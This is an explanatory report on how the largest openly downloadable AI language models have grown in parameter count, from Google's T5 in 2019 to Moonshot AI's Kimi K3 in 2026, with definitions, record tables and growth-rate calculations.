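# The growing size of the largest openly released AI models

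## What does it mean to call an open model the largest?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. It stores what it learned in training as a long list of numbers. Some companies keep that list on their own servers and sell access to the model, while others publish it for anyone to download, run and change. At the end of 2019, the largest downloadable model, Google's T5, had about 11 billion numbers. In July 2026, Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, published Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion.

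Finding the largest open model is mostly a matter of counting, but the answer depends on what one counts and when one considers a model open. A model can store far more numbers than it uses at any one moment, and its file can shrink while the count stays the same. Developers also often announce an "open" model weeks before anyone can download it.

### Parameters, tokens and weights

Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a row of numbers. The model combines these rows with its stored numbers, called parameters, layer after layer, mostly by multiplying and adding, until it has a score for every token that might come next. The parameters start out random. Training adjusts them a little at a time over trillions of tokens of text, and they stay fixed once training ends.

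"Weights" means nearly the same thing as "parameters". Strictly, a weight is a parameter that multiplies something, and a model also has a few parameters that do other jobs, but people use the two words interchangeably. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, describes AI weights as "the set of learned parameters that overlay the model architecture". The architecture is the plan of the layers. The weights are unusable without it, so a useful release includes at least enough code to load them into the right layers.

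### Open-weight is a weaker claim than open-source

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a policy report on how developers should release advanced models, uses "open-weight" for models whose parameters anyone can download and freely modify. The term covers only the parameters, so a developer can publish an open-weight model and keep the training text and code private.

Open source is a much stricter standard. Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, users must be able to run, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must publish the parameters, the complete code for training and running the model, and a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Many of the best-known downloadable models don't meet this standard. Slides from the OSPO Alliance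 (2025), a European open-source network, list Meta's Llama and Mistral's Mixtral as models that fail it, and OLMo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, as one that meets it.

Moonshot's models are open-weight only. The licence of Kimi K2, K3's predecessor from July 2025, requires very large businesses to display the name "Kimi K2" in their products. For that reason, the software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, did not accept it as "open source". K3's licence is stricter. A company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if its group takes in more than $20 million over twelve months. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives Moonshot credit for calling K3 "open weight" throughout its own materials. In the press, Lv (2026) used the stronger term in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First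 Open-Source 3T-Class Model* and described the licence as a modified version of the permissive MIT licence, a description Moonshot had dropped by then. Because of K3's licence, "the largest open-source model", taken literally, is some model other than K3.

### Total parameters and active parameters

A dense model uses nearly all of its parameters to process every token. Most of the largest recent models are mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

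Suppose the model has four layers. Each layer has an attention part with 1 million parameters, which lets a token draw on the tokens before it, and a feed-forward network with 2 million, which processes each token separately. A vocabulary table of 4 million parameters turns tokens into numbers at the start and numbers back into tokens at the end. The total, in millions, is 4 × (1 + 2) + 4 = 16. This version is dense, so it uses all 16 million parameters for every token.

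We can replace each feed-forward network with eight networks of the same size, called "experts", and add a router, a small component that scores the eight for each token and sends the token to the best two. The router has few enough parameters to ignore. The total becomes 4 × (1 + 8 × 2) + 4 = 72 million. Each token uses only two experts per layer, so the active parameters number 4 × (1 + 2 × 2) + 4 = 24 million. The model now has 4.5 times as many parameters as before, but the computation per token has increased by only half.

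If each layer instead has sixteen experts and the router still chooses two, the total rises to 136 million parameters while the active count stays at 24 million. A developer can therefore almost double the size of a model without adding to the arithmetic for each token. But all 136 million parameters must be stored and ready to use, because the router may choose any of the experts for the next token.

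Real models follow the same pattern but add a shared expert that handles every token. Raschka (2025) explains in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has one, probably so that the other experts need not each learn the same common patterns. The technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) compares DeepSeek-V3 with K2. For K3, the information about experts comes from Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, and the more exact parameter counts come from *Kimi K3*, Diogenes / Oratis's study notes on the model's technical report.

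| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share | Experts per MoE layer | Experts used per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% | 256 | 8, plus 1 shared |
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 3.1% | 384 | 8, plus 1 shared |
| Kimi K3 | 2.78 trillion | 104.2 billion | 3.7% | 896 | 16, plus 2 shared |

K2 has about 55% more total parameters than DeepSeek-V3 but roughly an eighth fewer active ones, so which model is larger depends on whether total or active parameters are counted. Models with similar totals can also have different active counts. Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral previewed in October 2026, has one trillion parameters, about as many as K2, but 49 billion of them are active, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). Meta's Llama 3 from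 2024 is a dense model, so all 405 billion of its parameters are active, almost four times as many as in K3.

Total parameters are the better basis for a size record, mainly because they determine how much anyone must download and store. Developers also publish the total more or less consistently, with exceptions mostly among small models. Raschka points out that Google often leaves the vocabulary table out of its counts. One Google chart gives 5.44 billion parameters for what is probably the "4-billion" version of its Gemma 3 model. Omitting the table hardly matters for a model of K3's size. K3's vocabulary has about 160,000 tokens, and each needs a row of 7,168 numbers, so one table has about 1.15 billion parameters. Even two such tables make up less than 0.1% of the total. Rounding changes the count more, as when Moonshot describes a model of 2.78 trillion parameters as "3T-class".

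### From parameters to terabytes

The size of the download follows from the number of parameters and the precision with which the developer stores each one:

file size in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Dividing by eight converts bits to bytes. At 16 bits, a common precision for training, each parameter takes two bytes. Quantization stores the parameters with fewer bits, and so less precisely, but doesn't change how many there are. A 4-bit number, for example, can take only sixteen values.

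| Bits per parameter | Kimi K2 (1.04 trillion) | Kimi K3 (2.78 trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.08 TB | 5.56 TB |
| 8 | 1.04 TB | 2.78 TB |
| 4 | 0.52 TB | 1.39 TB |
| Actual download | about 1.03 TB | 1.56 TB |

For K2, Willison's storage calculator showed 958.52 GB, slightly less than the formula gives at 8 bits. The difference is probably because the calculator used gigabytes of 2³⁰ bytes, as is common for computer memory, instead of one billion bytes. With that definition, 958.52 GB is about 1.03 trillion bytes, or very nearly one byte per parameter.

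K3's download is 1.56 TB. Running the formula backwards gives 1.56 × 8 ÷ 2.78, or about 4.5 bits per parameter. Moonshot stores the weights in a 4-bit format called MXFP4, which it applied during the later stages of training so that the model could adjust to the coarser numbers. MXFP4 also adds an 8-bit scaling factor to every block of 32 numbers, which brings the total to 4.25 bits per parameter. The remaining quarter bit probably comes from parts of the model that Moonshot left at higher precision, as engineers often do. For example, *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) describes a 4-bit copy of K2, made by the software company Red Hat, that compresses only the routed experts and leaves the attention parts, the shared experts and the output layer at 16 bits. Storing about 2% of K3's parameters at 16 bits would account for the difference.

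Between K2 and K3, the parameter count grew by a factor of 2.7, but the bits per parameter fell from about 8 to about 4.5, so the download grew by a factor of only about 1.5. At K2's precision, K3 would have filled nearly 2.8 TB. File size is therefore a poor way to rank models, though it matters a great deal to anyone who has to find hardware to run one.

### Which models count, and from what day

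A ranking by total parameters still needs rules for which models count, and the simplest rule concerns access. Some developers have given weights only to people who applied for them, as Meta did in 2022 with the full version of its OPT-175B model. As Özcan and colleagues use the term, a model is not open-weight if its developer can refuse outsiders access to the weights.

Release dates also complicate the label. Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026, and a headline on SiliconANGLE's *China's Moonshot throws down the gauntlet with Kimi K3* (2026) called it the world's largest open-weights model the same day. At that point, people outside the company could use K3 only through Moonshot's apps and its paid programming interface. The launch post, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), promised the full weights by 27 July. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* (2026) was more careful,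 saying that the promised release "would make" K3 the largest known open-weight model. Moonshot met its deadline. Willison and Lv both date the release to 27 July, while *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) gives 26 July, possibly just because of time zones.

Eleven days is a short gap, but the choice between the announcement date and the download date matters because companies can announce models they have not finished. On 8 July, Constantin (2026), in *MiniMax plans China's biggest AI model, and will open-source it*, reported that the Chinese company MiniMax was building a 2.7-trillion-parameter model and might publish it as early as that quarter. If plans counted, MiniMax would have taken the record eight days before Moonshot announced K3, with a model that nobody could download. The published model may also differ from the announced one. Mistral previewed Large 4 on 6 October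 and planned to release the weights on 27 October. By the time they were out, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, the company had trained the model for three more weeks and raised its scores in coding and cyber defence. The download date is also more practical because a developer can delay or cancel a planned release, but nobody can recall weights once they are public, as Özcan and colleagues stress.

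Which model is the largest also depends on what kinds of program are counted. Recommendation systems, which choose the videos or products that a website shows, can have enormous parameter counts because they store a row of numbers for every user and every item. A shop with a billion items and 128 numbers for each has 128 billion parameters in that table alone, though a single request reads only a few rows. Such a count mostly reflects the size of the catalogue, so comparing it with a language model's count would be misleading.

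Research models are harder to classify. Researchers sometimes build a very large model to test a method, then publish the weights without ever adapting it to answer questions or follow instructions. One example is Google's Switch-C, an early MoE model with 1.6 trillion parameters, which was bigger than K2 and several years older. It is better to count such models, because it is easier to establish whether a model can be downloaded than whether it is usable. Hardly anyone uses them, though, which is a fair argument for leaving them out, so a ranking that includes them should note wherever excluding them would change the record-holder.

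Further-trained versions of a model are easier to classify because they leave the size record unchanged, even if they matter a great deal to users. In November 2026 Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, the company built it by training K3 further on tasks from hundreds of fields, and it still has 2.8 trillion parameters. It is not an exact copy, since Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* shows that Moonshot also replaced the attention mechanism in 24 of the 93 layers. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6* describes a model that likewise has K2's trillion parameters and 384 experts. Ties between unrelated models also need a rule. Before K3, Country News' *Chinese startup unveils world's largest open AI model* (2026) put two Chinese models, Meituan's LongCat-2.0 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, level at 1.6 trillion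 parameters, and these rounded figures can't show which is larger.

From here on, the largest open model means the language or multimodal model with the most total parameters among those that anyone can download. (A multimodal model handles images or other media as well as text, as K3 does.) A model's tenure is the time it holds this size record. It begins on the day the model's weights become available, regardless of when the model was announced, and ends only when a model with more parameters becomes available. In a tie, the model that was available first keeps the record.

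## Which models have held the record, and who made them?

Kimi K3 has held the size record since 27 July 2026, when Moonshot published its weights. Before that, the largest downloadable model was probably DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in April 2026 with 1.6 trillion parameters. The previous record holder was Google's Switch-C, which held the record for almost four years, or Kimi K2 if research models don't count.

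One obscure model can hold the record for a long time, so it helps to keep both a size record, which includes research models, and a general-purpose record, which excludes them.

### The general-purpose record

| Model | Developer | Country | Weights available | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tenure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-11B | Google | United States | October 2019 | 11 billion | all | 12 months |
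| mT5-XXL | Google | United States | October 2020 | 13 billion | all | 15 months |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | United States, with volunteers elsewhere | 9 February 2022 | 20 billion | all | 12 weeks |
| OPT-30B | Meta | United States | 3 May 2022 | 30 billion | all | 7 weeks |
| YaLM-100B | Yandex | Russia | 23 June 2022 | 100 billion | all | 19 days |
| BLOOM | BigScience | International, led from France | 12 July 2022 | 176 billion | all | 14 months |
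| Falcon 180B | Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | 6 September 2023 | 180 billion | all | 6 months |
| Grok-1 | xAI | United States | 17 March 2024 | 314 billion | 79 billion | 38 days |
| Arctic | Snowflake | United States | 24 April 2024 | 480 billion | 17 billion | 8 months |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | China | 26 December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 6 months |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | China | 11 July 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 9 months |
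| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | China | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3 months |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | China | 27 July 2026 | 2.78 trillion | 104.2 billion | 4 months so far |

Google held the record for more than two years with two nearly identical models, T5 and mT5. T5 handles every task, such as translating or summarising, by turning one text into another. mT5 is a version for about a hundred languages, and it has more parameters mainly because covering so many languages requires a larger vocabulary table. Lists of open models often omit mT5, but this doesn't change which company held the record or the rough size of its model.

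GPT-2, the best-known open model of 2019, never held the record. OpenAI announced it in February of that year but held back the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, for fear of misuse. It released that version on 5 November, about two weeks after Google released T5, which was larger. GPT-J, released in June 2021, never held the record either. It was then the largest open model built in the style of OpenAI's GPT-3, but with 6 billion parameters it was only about half the size of T5.

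The record changed hands four times between February and July 2022, each time going to a very different kind of organisation. EleutherAI was a group of volunteers who met online and trained GPT-NeoX-20B on processors lent by a cloud company. Meta is one of the largest technology companies in the world. Yandex runs Russia's main search engine. BigScience was a temporary collaboration of about a thousand researchers, coordinated by the company Hugging Face, that trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer. The OPT-30B entry is most likely to surprise readers, because people remember OPT for its 175-billion-parameter version, which Meta gave only to applicants. Anyone could download the 30-billion version for free. A 66-billion version followed in June, but it didn't affect the record because Yandex released the larger YaLM-100B at about the same time.

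BLOOM then held the record for 14 months, until a research institute of the Abu Dhabi government published Falcon 180B, which was about 2% larger. That difference is too small to tell us much about the two models. The next two record holders, both from American companies, were much larger. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok-1, the first MoE model to hold the record. Snowflake, which sells data storage and analysis to businesses, passed it 38 days later with Arctic.

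Every record-holder since Grok-1 has been an MoE model, and none uses as many parameters per token as BLOOM or Falcon. K3 has more than fifteen times as many parameters as Falcon in total but uses a little over half as many per token.

When Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, many people mistakenly called it the largest open model. Arctic, which had come out three months earlier, had 75 billion more parameters. By most other measures, Llama was far larger. It was the largest dense open model, and it used 405 billion parameters for each token, while Arctic used 17 billion. Meta also trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, compared with 3.5 trillion for Arctic. By a standard estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, training Llama took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly a hundred times Arctic's 3.6 × 10²³. Arctic held the record for total parameters for eight months, but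 that record is a poor guide to which models mattered in 2024.

Only Chinese companies have held the general-purpose record since 26 December 2024. DeepSeek and Moonshot have alternated, with two models each. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey in Chinese, gives the same unrounded figures for K2 as Moonshot's technical report. V4-Pro's place is less certain because it ties with Meituan's LongCat-2.0 at a rounded 1.6 trillion parameters. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, may therefore have held the record for part of V4-Pro's three months.

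The Next Web's *Moonshot unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open AI model* pointed out that nobody outside Moonshot could confirm K3's parameter count before the weights were released. After the release, anyone could count the parameters in the files. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), published two days after the release, and the revised version of *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* both call K3 the largest open-weight model to date.

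The Next Web's early coverage gave K3 roughly 50 billion active parameters, but the abstract of Moonshot AI's technical report gives 104 billion. The lower figure equals 2.8 trillion multiplied by 16/896, the share of experts that the router picks for each token. That calculation treats the whole model as routed experts. The true figure is higher because every token also passes through the attention parts and the shared experts.

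### Switch-C and the four missing years

Google described Switch-C in January 2021. The company had already built another very large MoE model, GShard, in 2020, which *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* lists at more than 600 billion parameters. Google did not release GShard's weights, but it published Switch-C's in mid-2022. A copy in a more convenient format reached Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, that November.

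Switch-C has 1.571 trillion parameters. Each of its MoE layers has 2,048 experts, and the router sends each token to one of them. The researchers wanted to know how far they could raise the parameter count while adding almost no computation. According to their paper, Switch-C needs about a seventh as much computation as T5-11B to process the same text, although it has more than a hundred times as many parameters.

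If research models count, Switch-C held the record from mid-2022 until April 2026. BLOOM, Falcon 180B, Grok-1, Arctic, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 then never held it, because each was smaller than Switch-C, which was already available for download; Kimi K2 was smaller by a third. The end date is slightly uncertain because DeepSeek rounds V4-Pro's size to 1.6 trillion parameters. The exact count could be anywhere from 1.55 to 1.65 trillion, and most of that range is above Switch-C's 1.571 trillion. If V4-Pro is actually smaller than Switch-C, Switch-C kept the record until Kimi K3.

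Most lists of the largest open models leave out Switch-C, usually without comment, though it is larger than K2. On the day K2 came out, Willison wondered whether it was the largest open-weight model ever, and compared it with only one earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. A year later, The Next Web named V4-Pro and K2 as K3's open rivals and did not mention Switch-C.

There are decent reasons for forgetting Switch-C. Google trained it only to restore words missing from a text, so users have to train it further before it is much use. Its weights take up about 3.1 TB at 16 bits per parameter, twice as much as K3's. Another model in the same paper, which has 395 billion parameters and does about seven times as much computation on each text, beat it on a well-known test of answering questions about a passage.

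Switch-C is still larger than K2 and no harder to download than K3, so a claim in July 2025 that K2 was "the largest open model ever" was false. K2 was the largest general-purpose open model at the time. The general-purpose list is usually more informative, because it tracks what developers were willing to publish for people to use. The overall size record did not change between mid-2022 and April 2026, while the largest general-purpose model grew about tenfold.

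In December 2021, Meta researchers described a comparable research model, an MoE language model with 1.1 trillion parameters, trained to compare MoE with dense models. Meta seems to have shared the largest version only on request, in which case it was not open-weight and never held the record. If anyone could download it, it became the first open model with a trillion parameters in 2021 and held the record for about six months, until Google published Switch-C.

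Including models available on request changes the general-purpose list less. OPT-175B would have held the record from 3 May 2022, replacing OPT-30B and YaLM-100B on the list, until BLOOM was released ten weeks later with about a billion more parameters.

A stricter definition of "open" would exclude almost every release. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the training data information that the open-source definition requires. But Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) praises a Swiss public consortium for publishing the weights, data and training code of its national model, Apertus. The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters, about a fortieth as many as K3, and is among the largest models published so completely.

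### Did Kimi models lead for nine of twelve months?

When Moonshot AI launched K3 on 16 July 2026, it wrote that its models had been the largest open ones for nine months of the preceding year. This is correct for general-purpose models.

The twelve-month period began on 16 July 2025, five days after K2's release, when K2 was already the largest open model. It remained the largest until DeepSeek published V4-Pro in April 2026. Kimi therefore held the record for about nine months of the period, or between 8.5 and 9.5 depending on the exact date in April. K3 doesn't add to the total because its weights were not yet available.

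Other developers published models with about a trillion parameters during those months. Ant Group, a Chinese payments company, released Ling-1T in October 2025. Its parameter count, rounded to one trillion, is slightly lower than K2's 1.04 trillion. Moonshot's later versions of K2, such as Kimi K2.6, stayed the same size.

On the list that includes research models, though, no Kimi model held the record before K3, because Switch-C was larger than all of them. Moonshot's other statement in the same post, that K3 is the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters, is true on either list.

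### The runners-up of 2026

| Model | Developer | Weights available | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 27 July 2026 | 2.78 trillion | 104.2 billion |
| MiniMax M4 | MiniMax | not yet, as of 4 December 2026 | 2.74 trillion | 66 billion |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | after 29 July 2026 | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion |
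| LongCat-2.0 | Meituan | before K3 | 1.6 trillion | unconfirmed |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | late October 2026 | 1 trillion | 49 or 52 billion |

The second-largest model that anyone can download is Qwen3.8-Max, from the Chinese internet company Alibaba. It has never been the largest open model, although some web pages call it that. Alibaba showed a preview on 19 July 2026, eight days before K3's weights came out, and could have taken the record for a few days by publishing its own weights then. But on 29 July, two days after K3's release, Xinhua was still reporting that Alibaba would publish them soon.

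The mistake may come from a careless reading of accurate descriptions. NVIDIA, whose processors many companies use to run such models, introduced Qwen3.8-Max as Alibaba's "largest open-weight model". This description compares it only with Alibaba's other models.

MiniMax came closer to K3 and at one point planned to pass it. The 2.7-trillion-parameter model that Constantin reported in July was called M3 Pro internally and was to be about six times as large as the company's main model at the time, the 428-billion-parameter M3. By late August, MiniMax expected M3 Pro to have about 3 trillion parameters, which would have been enough for the record. 每经网's *MiniMax：未来MiniMax M3 Pro的参数规模预计提升至约3T* (2026) reported this figure from the company's half-year results call.

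MiniMax launched M4 on the evening of 3 December. It is almost certainly the same project, since Constantin had noted that the name might change. 刘 (2026) reported in *MiniMax发布旗舰模型M4* that the model has 2.74 trillion parameters and uses 66 billion of them per token. MiniMax (2026) gives the same figures and writes that persistent limits on computing power make very large models especially difficult to train. It is unclear whether such limits kept the model below 3 trillion parameters.

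M4 has about 40 billion fewer parameters than K3, a difference of 1.4%. Both counts are given in trillions to two decimal places, so rounding can't reverse their order. Rounding to one decimal place gives 2.7 and 2.8 trillion, which makes the gap look bigger than it is.

M4 was also not yet an open-weight model when it launched. People could use it only through MiniMax's coding product and API. According to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026), the company plans to publish the weights after internal and external safety evaluations, which it hopes to finish within weeks. In July it had been aiming for the third quarter. According to another TechNode headline from the same day, DeepSeek has set safety conditions for publishing the weights of its most capable models. Announcements by Chinese developers may therefore become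 a less reliable guide to what people can download, and when.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro ties K3 in size, so it does not set a new record. No larger downloadable model is known as of early December 2026, and M4 will not break the record when its weights come out.

### The largest American and European models

American developers held the general-purpose record for most of the time until the end of 2024, but have not held it since. The last American model to hold it was Arctic, with 480 billion parameters. The large American releases that followed were all smaller: Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion parameters, in April 2025, and Trinity Large, also with 400 billion, from the start-up Arcee. Meta also announced Llama 4 Behemoth, with nearly 2 trillion parameters, but never published its weights.

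The American record is less clear for 2026. In December 2025 NVIDIA announced Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open model of about 500 billion parameters, which would be slightly larger than Arctic. Mozilla's September 2026 edition noted that a major American laboratory had resumed publishing weights in the previous six weeks. The Next Web listed Inkling, from the American start-up Thinking Machines, among the open models that were catching up with closed ones. Amazon followed with Ergo at the start of December 2026. This report has no confirmed parameter count for Inkling or Ergo, so either could be the largest American open model. Arctic's 480 billion parameters, about 17% of K3's total, is best treated as a minimum for the American record.

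American models can also be absent from comparisons of open models. In *JFinBench*, Sugiura, Makino and Ishida (2026) tested twelve recent models on Japanese financial exams. Of the nine open-weight models, eight were Chinese and one was French. They chose only models that accept images, so the selection may not represent open models as a whole, but two years earlier a similar selection would almost certainly have included a Llama model.

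The French model was Mistral Large 4. Since 2024, Mistral has made all the largest open models from a European company:

| Model | Weights available | Total parameters | General-purpose record at the time | Share of the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | April 2024 | 141 billion | Grok-1, 314 billion | 45% |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | 675 billion | Kimi K2, 1.04 trillion | 65% |
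| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 1 trillion | Kimi K3, 2.78 trillion | 36% |

It is debatable whether BLOOM counts as European. Its researchers came from dozens of countries, and Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York, but the company's founders are French and the model was trained on a computer near Paris. If BLOOM is European, Europe held the world record for 14 months, and Mixtral 8x22B was never the largest European model, because BLOOM was bigger. YaLM-100B could also count as European, since Yandex is based in Moscow, but that would add only 19 days to Europe's total.

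Mistral Large 4's total is easy to compare with the others, but reports differ on its active count. Coverage of the preview gave 49 billion, and Stanciuc, writing when the weights came out, gave 52 billion. The three weeks of extra training in between would not normally change the number. More likely, one figure includes a part that the other leaves out, such as the component that processes images.

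Mistral has been about a year behind the Chinese companies in model size. Mistral Large 3 reached the size of DeepSeek-V3 a little over 11 months after DeepSeek published V3. Mistral Large 4 reached a trillion parameters 15 months after Moonshot's K2, and by then Moonshot had published a model almost three times as large.

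## How fast has the record risen, and how certain is the rate?

Between the end of 2024 and July 2026, the largest general-purpose open model grew about 2.5-fold a year, doubling roughly every nine months. The sizes are well known, but the rate depends heavily on the dates chosen. Starting from other record-holders, or ending today instead of in July, gives rates from 1.9-fold to 2.6-fold a year. Including research models lowers the rate to less than 1.2-fold a year. Measured by active parameters, the largest open model hasn't grown since 2024.

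### Calculating the rate

Growth of this kind compounds, like interest, so the useful figure is the number by which the size multiplies each year:

annual growth = (later size ÷ earlier size)^(1 ÷ years between them)

The doubling time follows from it:

doubling time in years = log 2 ÷ log (annual growth)

DeepSeek published DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, on 26 December 2024. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, with 2,780 billion, on 27 July 2026. The record therefore grew 4.14-fold in 578 days, or 1.58 years. This is equivalent to growing 2.46-fold a year, or doubling in a little over nine months.

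The same steps work from any starting model. The table's last column uses the same sizes but ends on 5 December 2026, when K3 still held the record.

| Starting model | Available from | Size | Annual growth to K3's release | Doubling time | Annual growth to 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | November 2019 | 1.5 billion | 3.1-fold | 7 months | 2.9-fold |
| T5-11B | October 2019 | 11 billion | 2.3-fold | 10 months | 2.2-fold |
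| BLOOM | July 2022 | 176 billion | 2.0-fold | 12 months | 1.9-fold |
| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | 180 billion | 2.6-fold | 9 months | 2.3-fold |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 2.5-fold | 9 months | 2.1-fold |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 2.6-fold | 9 months | 2.0-fold |
| Switch-C (research model) | mid-2022 | 1.57 trillion | 1.15-fold | 5 years | 1.14-fold |

Starting from GPT-2 gives the highest rate, 3.1-fold, but GPT-2 is a poor starting point because it never held the record. Starting from T5 lowers the rate to 2.3-fold, even though the two models were released only about two weeks apart.

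Including Switch-C gives by far the lowest rate. On the list that includes research models, the record stood still for almost four years and then rose by about three-quarters, nearly all of it on the day K3 came out. Google published Switch-C, which has about 1.6 trillion parameters, before anyone published a general-purpose model of even 200 billion. Much of the growth in the general-purpose record since 2022 therefore comes from developers releasing usable models of a size that researchers had already reached in an experiment. The general-purpose rate is still the better guide to the size of models people will be able to download and use, but it is a poor guide to how fast the largest size anyone can build is rising.

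Moonshot AI says in its publicity that K3 has about 2.5 times the "scaling efficiency" of K2, meaning that it gets more improvement from the same amount of training computation. This 2.5 is unrelated to the growth in parameters.

### Why the choice of dates matters so much

Thirteen general-purpose models have held the record since 2019, so it has jumped twelve times. The smallest jump was 2%, from BLOOM to Falcon 180B, and the largest was more than threefold, from OPT-30B to YaLM-100B. The median jump was about 1.5-fold.

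The record has jumped so few times that a single jump can change the rate a great deal. On 26 July 2026, the largest downloadable general-purpose model was DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at 1.6 trillion parameters, and growth since K2 came to 1.5-fold a year. One day later, with K3's weights available, the same calculation gave 2.6-fold. The rate is even less certain when measured only from V4-Pro to K3. The size rose 1.74-fold in about three months, which is equivalent to between sixfold and tenfold a year, depending on the exact day in April when V4-Pro came out.

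The starting point matters as much. BLOOM and Falcon 180B are almost the same size, but Falcon came 14 months later. Starting from BLOOM gives 2.0-fold because it includes those 14 months, in which the record hardly moved, while starting from Falcon gives 2.6-fold. Someone could therefore make growth look faster or slower by choosing where to start, without misstating a number.

Fitting a line through all the records, instead of joining two of them, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A least-squares fit to the logarithms of all thirteen sizes gives growth of 2.4-fold a year, while starting from BLOOM gives 2.0-fold. Fitting only the last four records, from DeepSeek-V3 to K3, gives 2.3-fold, or 1.9-fold without K3. All thirteen points lie close to their fitted line, but this is weak evidence that growth is steady, because a record can only go up and so almost any list of records will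 look like a rising line.

Growth rates calculated up to the day of a new record also tend to be too high. The record stays flat between jumps while its smooth trend keeps rising, so it is above the trend just after a jump and below it just before the next one. If the calculation also starts on the day of a new record, the errors at the two ends partly cancel, but they cancel fully only if the two jumps were equally large. DeepSeek-V3 was 1.4 times the size of the previous record-holder, and K3 was 1.74 times. People are also most likely to calculate a growth rate when a new record is in the news, which leaves out the flat months that follow.

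Ending the measurement on 5 December could instead understate the growth rate, since a larger model might be released next week. The rate since DeepSeek-V3 is therefore best given as a range, from 2.1-fold to 2.5-fold a year.

The size of the second-largest general-purpose model depends less on one company's ambitions than the record does, so it provides another check on the rate. When DeepSeek-V3 came out, the second-largest was Snowflake's Arctic, with 480 billion parameters. In early December 2026 it is Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion. That is a fivefold rise in 1.94 years, or 2.3-fold a year, slightly faster than the record's 2.1-fold a year over the same period. K3 is therefore not an outlier. Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* also reported that several other Chinese developers had passed a trillion parameters before K3 appeared.

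### The trend since July 2026

5 December is 131 days, or 0.36 years, after K3's release. If the record had kept growing 2.5-fold per year, it would have risen in that time by a factor of 2.5^0.36, or 1.39, to about 3.9 trillion parameters. The largest model that anyone can download still has 2.8 trillion, about 28% less.

This shortfall is weak evidence of a slowdown, because a similar one after K2 later closed. Growth of 2.5-fold a year from K2's release would have brought the record to about 2 trillion parameters by early April 2026. The record was still 1.04 trillion, roughly half of that, and it would have been reasonable to conclude that growth had stopped. By the end of July, the trend had reached 2.7 trillion and K3 had raised the record to 2.78 trillion.

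One ordinary release could also still close the present gap. A median jump of 1.5-fold would take the record to about 4.3 trillion parameters, a size the 2.5-fold trend from K3 reaches in mid-January 2027. If the record hasn't moved by that spring, closing the gap will take an unusually large model, and the case for a slowdown will be much stronger.

### Active parameters give a different history

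The calculation can be repeated for active parameters using either the active count of whichever model holds the size record or the highest active count of any general-purpose open model, whatever its total size.

| Period | Total parameters of the record-holder | Active parameters of the record-holder | Highest active count of any open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM to K3 (4.0 years) | 2.0-fold a year | 0.88-fold a year | 1.2-fold a year |
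| DeepSeek-V3 to K3 (1.6 years) | 2.5-fold a year | 1.9-fold a year | no growth |
| Kimi K2 to K3 (1.0 year) | 2.6-fold a year | 3.0-fold a year | no growth |

BLOOM used all of its 176 billion parameters for every token, while K3 uses 104.2 billion. The record-holder's active parameter count therefore fell by about 12% a year over those four years, while its total count doubled annually. The active count fell early, when mixture-of-experts models replaced dense ones, and was lowest in April 2024, when Arctic used 17 billion. K3 has 2.7 times as many total parameters as K2 but 3.2 times as many active ones, so the trend toward smaller active shares has reversed, at least for Moonshot.

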